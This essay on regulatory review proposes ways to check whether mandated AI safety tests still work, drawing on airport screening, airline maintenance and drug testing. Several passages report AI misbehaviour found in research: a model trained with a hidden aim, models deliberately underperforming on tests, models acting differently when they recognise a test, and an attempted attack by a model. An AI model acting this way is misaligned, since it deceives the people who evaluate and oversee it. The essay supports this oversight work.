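Some regulators plan for new evidence when they adopt a rule. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched American health, safety and environmental regulation for programmes that had both committed to re-examining their rules and arranged to produce the knowledge they would need. They found few.

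The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years with advice from independent scientists. When the agency introduced a limit on fine particles in 1997, the evidence was disputed, and Congress paid for a large research programme on their effects, which gave the next reviewers new studies to consider. The agency has often missed the five-year deadline, but campaign groups and states have repeatedly sued to enforce it, whereas there is little consequence for missing a review under the British clause.

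AI regulators could copy this arrangement by having the law that requires an evaluation also fund research on it. They would need a shorter cycle, because by the time a five-year study of a test for 2026 models was finished, nobody might be using those models.

### Reviews as a tool for deregulation

Supporters of safety rules have reason to be suspicious of these clauses. The British government wants to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, and Gibson presents reviews as a way to find rules that burden business and hold back growth. A review with that purpose can easily favour removal. The cost of an AI evaluation appears in companies' accounts, but its main benefit may be preventing an accident, which does not. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, warns in *Put people at the core of rulemaking* that efforts to simplify rules could turn into "outright deregulation"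 and lower protection for workers.

The risk that laws will lapse without review is most obvious when many expire on the same date. In September 2022 the British government introduced a bill under which the laws it had kept from its time in the EU would expire by December 2023 unless ministers decided otherwise. The government first counted about 2,400 laws, but the true number was probably close to 4,000. Reviewing them all would have meant more than 200 decisions a month, so many might have lapsed because officials had not reached them. In May 2023, after opposition in Parliament, the government replaced the general expiry date with a list of about 600 laws to expire.

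American presidents can attempt something similar by executive order. In April 2025 President Trump signed *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, which required agencies that regulate energy to put expiry dates on many existing rules, generally a year ahead. An agency could extend a rule for up to five years at a time after inviting comments on the rule's costs and benefits. In January 2021 Trump's first administration had adopted a related rule under which most regulations of the federal health department would eventually have expired unless the department reviewed them on schedule. The Biden administration withdrew that rule in 2022, before it took effect.

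These examples are a stronger argument against expiry dates that arrive faster than anybody can do the reviews than against reviewing rules at all. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Defra improves performance on post implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025) lists questions that could favour either side, including whether a rule met its objectives, whether it had unintended consequences and whether an alternative would work better. The OECD's *Way forward towards efficient and effective regulatory simplification* similarly recommends using evidence to decide what to simplify. Honest answers to these questions could lead to a stricter test, as the doubts about the European emissions test should have done.

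A neutral clause would also require evidence for removing a rule. American law already contains a version of this principle. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not given adequate reasons. An automatic expiry date could weaken that protection, since a rule can lapse without anyone explaining why. Gibson and Kenche add that removing a rule is different from never having adopted it, because companies have already paid to adapt and undoing the changes may bring further costs.

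Even a neutral review needs a default for cases in which the evidence is too weak to settle the question. For example, an AI test that cost £10 million a year and might prevent a £2 billion accident would be worth keeping if it lowered the yearly chance of that accident by more than 0.5 percentage points. If reviewers could say only that the reduction was between 0.1 and 1 point, the test would continue under an ordinary review clause but end under a sunset clause, even though the evidence was the same. A legislature could instead extend the test once, for perhaps two years, and require the agency to collect the missing evidence in that time.

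## Ways to check whether a required test still works

An agency with two years to find out whether an AI test worked could choose among several methods. Airports, medical laboratories and airlines have used most of them, some for decades. The choice depends mainly on how many failures there are to study and how much of the work must stay secret.

### Planting faults

An organiser prepares some systems with a known fault and others without one, then gives them all to testers who don't know which are which. The organiser measures the share of planted faults the testers find and the share of sound systems they wrongly call faulty. The second measure is necessary because a tester who called every system faulty would score perfectly on the first.

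Suppose testers find 14 of 20 planted faults. Their detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. If they find all 20, their true miss rate could still be about 14%, because testers who miss 14% of faults would find all 20 about one time in twenty. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, they would have to find all of 59 planted faults, and to show that it is below 1%, all of about 300.

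The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses this method on airport screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how undercover staff try to get guns and simulated bombs past checkpoint and checked-baggage screening. One TSA office had headquarters staff repeat airport staff's tests to see whether the airports were testing properly. After comparing detection rates from more than 15,000 tests, GAO concluded that this office had not been able to ensure the quality of its results. A planted fault is only useful if the people being checked don't know about it, and screeners may well recognise a colleague from their own airport.

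The government classifies the detection rates. ABC News obtained one set in 2015 and reported that undercover investigators got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Even allowing for chance, the screeners were probably finding no more than about one in eight of these items. The government has good reason to keep the rates secret, since attackers would like to know which weapons screeners miss, but the public therefore can't tell whether screening has improved.

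Finding a weakness did not ensure that anyone fixed it. In 2015, the TSA began a process for fixing vulnerabilities that its inspectors submitted. By September 2018, inspectors had submitted nine, and the agency had formally resolved none. In some cases, assigning an office to the problem took up to seven months. GAO reported that the agency's parent department later added deadlines for the main steps.

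Researchers have planted faults in AI models too. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three identified the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not identify it. One model and four teams are too few to estimate detection rates reliably, but the result suggests that an auditor's access matters a great deal.

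Britain's AI Security Institute reported a less encouraging result that December. One group of researchers prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second group could not reliably tell these from the others. A little extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

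A regulator that wanted to use planted faults would need somebody to make altered models, keep them out of use, and hide from the testers which models were altered. It might be able to afford twenty such models, but probably not 300. The variety of faults matters as well as the number of models. AuditBench, a collection of altered models that researchers released in early 2026, has 56 models but only 14 different hidden behaviours, so it gives less information than 56 unrelated faults would.

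The main objection is that planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident during training, so a high detection rate could be falsely reassuring. A low rate is harder to dismiss, because testers who can't find planted flaws are unlikely to do better with subtler ones.

### Giving several testers the same sample

A proficiency exercise checks the people who run a test. Under US rules, a medical laboratory typically receives five samples three times a year, the contents of which are known to the organiser. The laboratory must treat them like patient samples and may not compare answers with other laboratories before the deadline. For most kinds of test, it must get at least 80% right.

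Five samples are too few to reliably catch a mediocre laboratory in one round. A laboratory that gets 70% of such samples right will pass a round 53% of the time. But it will pass all three rounds in a year only about 15% of the time, so repeating a small exercise makes it much more likely to catch such a laboratory.

Government AI institutes began joint exercises in November 2024, when experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In July 2025, a larger group tested AI agents on hacking, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The group focused on comparing methods and did not try to rank the models.

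In these exercises, unlike the medical ones, nobody knew the right answer. If one institute reports that a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 50%, the second may have used better tools or a more generous marking scheme. If both report 30%, they may have made the same mistake, such as forgetting to give the model any tools. Agreement between testers shows that a procedure is repeatable, which is necessary for validity but doesn't establish it. Adding a few models with planted faults would give the institutes some known answers.

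Even simple outside checks seem to be rare in AI safety research. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with only ten of them, the 95% interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%, which would still be a minority.

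To hold regular exercises, institutes would need the same version of each model and the same permission to probe it. Developers may refuse for commercial or security reasons. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, lists secure access for independent third parties among its priorities. Without that access, institutes can practise on openly available models, but their results may not apply to the more capable models that the laws mainly concern.

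### How airlines re-examined scheduled overhauls

Planted faults and shared samples are artificial, but a regulator with enough records can also study what happens in ordinary use. Airlines did this with scheduled overhauls, one of their most expensive safety routines. In the 1950s, mechanics took apart and restored many aircraft parts after a fixed number of flying hours, even if nothing seemed wrong. Engineers assumed that parts became more likely to fail as they aged, so each part must have a right time for overhaul.

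*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a book that United Airlines produced for the US Defense Department, describes how this belief collapsed. The Federal Aviation Administration had found that airlines could not control the failure rate of certain engines by any practical change in their overhaul schedules. In 1960 it formed a task force with the airlines to investigate. The task force concluded the following year that reliability and the timing of overhauls were "not necessarily directly associated".

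Airline analysts checked this by dividing a part's life into age bands. For each band, they counted how many parts entered it and how many of those failed within it. If a part wears out, the share that fails should rise in the later bands. Nowlan and Heap recommend choosing a period with at least 20 failures. They illustrate the method with three months of records from 1974 for an engine used on the Boeing 737.

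| Age of engine, in flying hours | Hours flown in this band | Failures | Failures per 10,000 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 400 | 16,000 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 400 to 800 | 13,800 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 13,700 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 to 5,200 | 14,900 | 15 | 10.1 |

In this table the failure rate more than quadruples after 1,600 hours. But when Nowlan and Heap grouped the same 30 failures into three bands instead of four, the rate doubled after 1,200 hours. An analyst who wanted to keep or drop an overhaul could choose bands that supported that decision. Nowlan and Heap preferred to draw a smooth curve through the running total of failures, though this also requires some judgement.

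United found that 89% of the items it analysed had no age at which they began to wear out, so an age limit could not make them more reliable. Another 5% became gradually more likely to fail, with no clear turning point, and only 6% showed pronounced wear. For many complex items, overhauls increased the failure rate, because newly overhauled parts were often the most likely to fail.

The records also showed that experienced inspectors could be wrong. In 1959 a team examined two types of piston engine that had reached their age limits. It advised extending the limit for one, whose parts it thought were in good condition, and advised against an extension for the other because it thought many parts were too worn to last much longer. United extended both limits. The second engine received an unfavourable inspection report at every step, but its limit eventually reached 3,300 hours without the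 expected rise in failures. AI developers also turn to expert opinion when their tests can no longer settle a question, as Anthropic did when it surveyed its staff. The airlines' experience is a reason to check such opinions against later events.

The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, in 1959, scheduled 339 items for overhaul. The programme for the DC-10, which airlines adopted in the early 1970s, scheduled seven. Some of this drop came from better design, since newer aircraft had more backup systems and engineers could inspect more parts without removing them. Nowlan and Heap say that reliability did not suffer. Their employer saved a lot of money, but the regulator had taken part from the beginning and approved the new programmes.

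The FAA did all this without rewriting its basic rule. Its regulations still required airlines to set time limits for overhauls, "or standards for determining time limitations". Because of that last phrase, the FAA could approve programmes that made little use of fixed limits. If a law had listed the 339 items, the FAA would have found it much harder to approve such programmes.

An AI regulator could use the method to decide when developers should repeat an evaluation. Suppose a law requires developers to test every model in use each quarter. After two years, 200 repeat tests of unchanged models have found nothing new, while 40 tests of models that had just gained new tools have found six serious problems. The regulator would have good grounds to require a test after every significant change instead of every quarter. To make this comparison, it would need developers to record every test,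 change and later failure in the same format.

The main difficulty in applying this method to AI is that a frontier developer has a few models, each different from the last, whereas airlines had many copies of the same engine and could watch dozens fail without losing an aircraft. The AI failures that matter most are also too harmful to allow for the sake of collecting data. The method therefore suits common and less serious failures, such as an agent deleting files without permission. The records may not be enough to tell whether those failures predict the serious ones.

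### Tying the amount of testing to the results

The Department of Transportation's *Random Drug Testing Program* (1994) tied the required amount of testing to the results. Since 1988, the US government had required random drug tests of transport workers in safety-sensitive jobs. The number of tests an employer carried out each year had to equal at least 50% of the number of those workers. Under the 1994 rule, this minimum may drop to 25% for an industry after two years in which fewer than 1% of its tests are positive. It returns to 50% if the positive rate is 1% or higher in any one year.

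The rule deliberately makes it harder to reduce testing than to increase it. A reduction requires two good years and an official's consent, while FMCSA, the agency that regulates trucking, describes the increase as automatic. The department chose 1% because even heavily tested workforces, such as the military, never reached zero. It believed that a small group of users, always under 1%, would continue no matter how often they were tested.

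The department had some experimental evidence. From July 1991, four railways tested at a rate of 50% and four others at 25%. Heavier testing may have deterred some people, since the share of positive tests fell from 1.1% to 0.77% by the third year in the 50% group, but only from 0.89% to 0.86% in the 25% group. Over the three years as a whole, the groups differed little, with 0.82% of tests positive in the 50% group and 0.89% in the 25% group. The published figures leave out the number of tests in each group, so we can't tell how much of these differences was due to chance.

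Airlines and many others asked for a 10% drug-testing rate, which the government already allowed for alcohol tests in industries with few violations. The department refused, partly because with so few tests it would be slow to notice if drug use rose again. A rule that adjusts the testing rate based on results has to require enough tests to show when the rate should change.

In trucking, the random drug testing rate has since fallen and risen again. FMCSA cut it to 25% for 2016, after the share of positive results had stayed below 1% from 2011 to 2013. That share was 0.7% in 2016 and 0.8% in 2017, according to Safety+Health's *FMCSA increases percentage rate for random drug testing of CMV drivers*. It reached 1% in 2018, and the testing rate returned to 50% in 2020 at an estimated cost of $50 million to $70 million. The rate for pipeline workers also rose to 50% in 2025, Transport Topics'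 *FMCSA Retains Fleets' 50% Random Drug Testing Rate in 2025* (2025) reported. Aviation's rate is still 25% in 2026.

None of this shows that less testing led truck drivers to use more drugs, since drug use may have been rising anyway. The rule doesn't require knowing the cause, but it does require an honest and accurate count. In the early 1990s, the figures for truck drivers varied widely depending on who counted.

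| Who counted | Tests | Positive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trucking association's survey of members testing at 50%, 1992 | 22,577 | 1.2% |
| Government inspections of company programmes, first half of fiscal year 1993 | 28,250 | 3.1% |
| Roadside tests in four states | 30,912 | 4.6% |

Part of the gap arose because only 120 of the 300 companies in the association's survey replied, and because the inspectors had chosen some companies for their past safety problems. Even so, a regulator that relied on companies' own reports might have halved testing in an industry with a much bigger problem than the regulator knew. The department therefore counts refusals as well as positive results, and it can block a reduction if an audit suggests that companies have falsified their reports.

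The rule also adjusts only how often people are tested, without checking whether the test works. If workers learned to cheat, the positive rate would fall and the government would require fewer tests. Conversely, better detection can raise the positive rate even if drug use stays the same. Several employers asked for an allowance for this when a stricter laboratory standard was about to identify more marijuana users. The department refused, saying that better detection was no reason to lower its standards.

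For AI, a regulator could have outsiders repeat half of each developer's safety evaluations, and reduce this to a quarter after two years without a serious discrepancy. It would have to choose the evaluations at random and count refusals to cooperate against the developer. The weakness is that there are few developers and models. With 40 repeats a year, a single discrepancy is 2.5% of the total, so a 1% threshold would allow none. Passing it for two years would require 80 repeats without a discrepancy, which would still be consistent with a true discrepancy rate of nearly 4%.

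### Hidden questions and scheduled changes

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. To check this, an evaluator writes new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compares the model's scores on the old and new sets. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, while the most advanced models showed little difference.

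An evaluator can also keep some questions permanently secret, but they are hard to protect because testing a model on the developer's servers sends the questions to the developer. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from spotting ambiguous questions or wrong official answers. One compromise is to use each set of questions for a limited time and then publish it. An AI institute would need a steady supply of new questions and a secure place to run them. Even new questions would not help if a model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

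Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, changes the whole test on a schedule. It publishes its plans years ahead and now intends to revise its main procedures every three years. It can replace a test without proof that the existing one has failed and, because its ratings are not a legal requirement for selling a car, without waiting for a legislature.

The Fiat Punto shows how much the standard can change. It earned five stars in 2005 and none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017. In that time the tests had become harder and had begun to reward technology the Punto lacked, such as automatic braking, though the car itself was no more dangerous in a crash. It was still on sale, and comparing its old rating with a new car's would have badly misled a buyer, so Euro NCAP attaches a year to every rating.

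An AI test with scheduled revisions would lose comparability in the same way, unless the old and new versions overlapped for a while. Three years would be far too long between revisions, and announcing the new test early would give developers time to train for it. Crash tests are announced early partly so that manufacturers can prepare, which usually leads them to build safer cars, but an AI developer that prepares for a known set of questions may only produce a model that answers them.

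### Comparing an incident with the evaluation before it

After a serious incident, investigators can look up the system's last evaluation and find out why it did not prevent the harm, which suggests what needs to change.

| What the investigators find | What probably needs changing |
|---|---|
| Nobody had tested for this danger | The range of dangers that the tests cover |
| Testers had looked for the danger and found none | The method of the test |
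| Testers had found the danger, but the company went ahead | The rules for acting on a result |
| The company had changed the model or its tools since the test | The timing of the test |

Only the second case is direct evidence against the test's validity. If an inquiry treated every incident as a failed test, it might make developers run a harder version of a test that had given the right answer.

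US airlines had 73 fatal accidents between 1965 and 1975, in about 54 million flights, and 11 involved a mechanical failure. Nowlan and Heap similarly reviewed those 11 to see which ones scheduled maintenance might have prevented. Even with hindsight, they thought that more or better maintenance could not have prevented more than half of them. In two cases, for example, turbulence had broken a structure that seemed sound.

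Eleven accidents in eleven years were too few for useful statistics. The FAA's suggested target for the most dangerous failures was even stricter, at no more than one in a billion flights. Nowlan and Heap noted that American airlines would need about 200 years to fly that many, so any proof that an aircraft met the target would rest on assumed failure rates. To meet it on paper, mechanics would have had to check one control unit every 125 hours, although its designers expected it to fail only once in 167,000 hours. Navaie cites the one-in-a-billion figure as an example of a high standard, but thinks AI alignment lacks the records needed to make any such number meaningful.

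Airlines had few accidents to learn from, so they learned from lesser events. Nowlan and Heap rank the information from operations by importance, from failures that could affect safety down to the condition of parts that were still working. AI investigators could likewise study near misses, such as an attack that a monitoring system stopped. Järviniemi and colleagues did part of this work when they rebuilt Mythos 5's attempted attack on real people as a simulation. A simulation that reproduces an incident can be used to test later models.

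When Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry and government to rank priorities for AI security, incident sharing came second in importance and better audit protocols came seventh. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, investigators may often find that companies were at fault for how they used their tests, or for not running them.

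Investigators would need the evaluation records as well as the incident report, and companies that may be sued have a reason to withhold both. Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and get some protection from penalties in return. A similar arrangement for AI would probably lead companies to report more near misses. It should not cover serious harm, because a company could then report an incident mainly to protect itself.

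### A standing body that can advise stopping

These methods produce evidence only if somebody decides to use them. Nowlan and Heap recommend that an airline review its whole maintenance programme every three to five years to remove tasks that are no longer useful. The reviewers should come from each department involved and be "fully prepared to challenge" any task. When the Boeing 747 had been in service for six years, such a review cut the labour in one package of checks by 21%. Reviewers can also add missing tasks or shorten intervals that have become too long, which makes the review harder to dismiss as cost-cutting.

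An airline benefits directly from dropping a useless task, but a government usually doesn't, so it may need a permanent body to check whether required tests are still useful. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on which diseases to screen for. It reviews each one regularly, even if no one has complained, and can advise ending a programme as well as starting one. It doesn't run the screening programmes itself, so it has less to lose if one closes.

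In the early 2010s, the committee recommended that Britain stop testing pregnant women for immunity to rubella. Vaccination had made the infection very rare, the test sometimes gave misleading results, and vaccinating women before pregnancy protected them better. England ended the test in April 2016. Even with a clear recommendation, the change took several years, partly because health services had to make sure women could still get the vaccine. Montana, by comparison, kept its rubella test for brides until 2019.

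An equivalent committee for AI would need access to confidential test results, a budget for planted faults and repeat tests, and members who could interpret the results. Many of the people who know most about AI evaluations have a conflict of interest because they work for developers or sell the tests, but the committee could take evidence from them without giving them a vote. It would also need to meet far more often than a medical committee, because a test could become useless between yearly meetings.

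Ministers could ignore a committee's advice, as British departments have ignored many recommendations from their own reviews. A law could give the regulator, say, three months to accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. Sharing the decision with the committee would also make it less risky for an official to drop a test, especially if the committee recommended a replacement at the same time.
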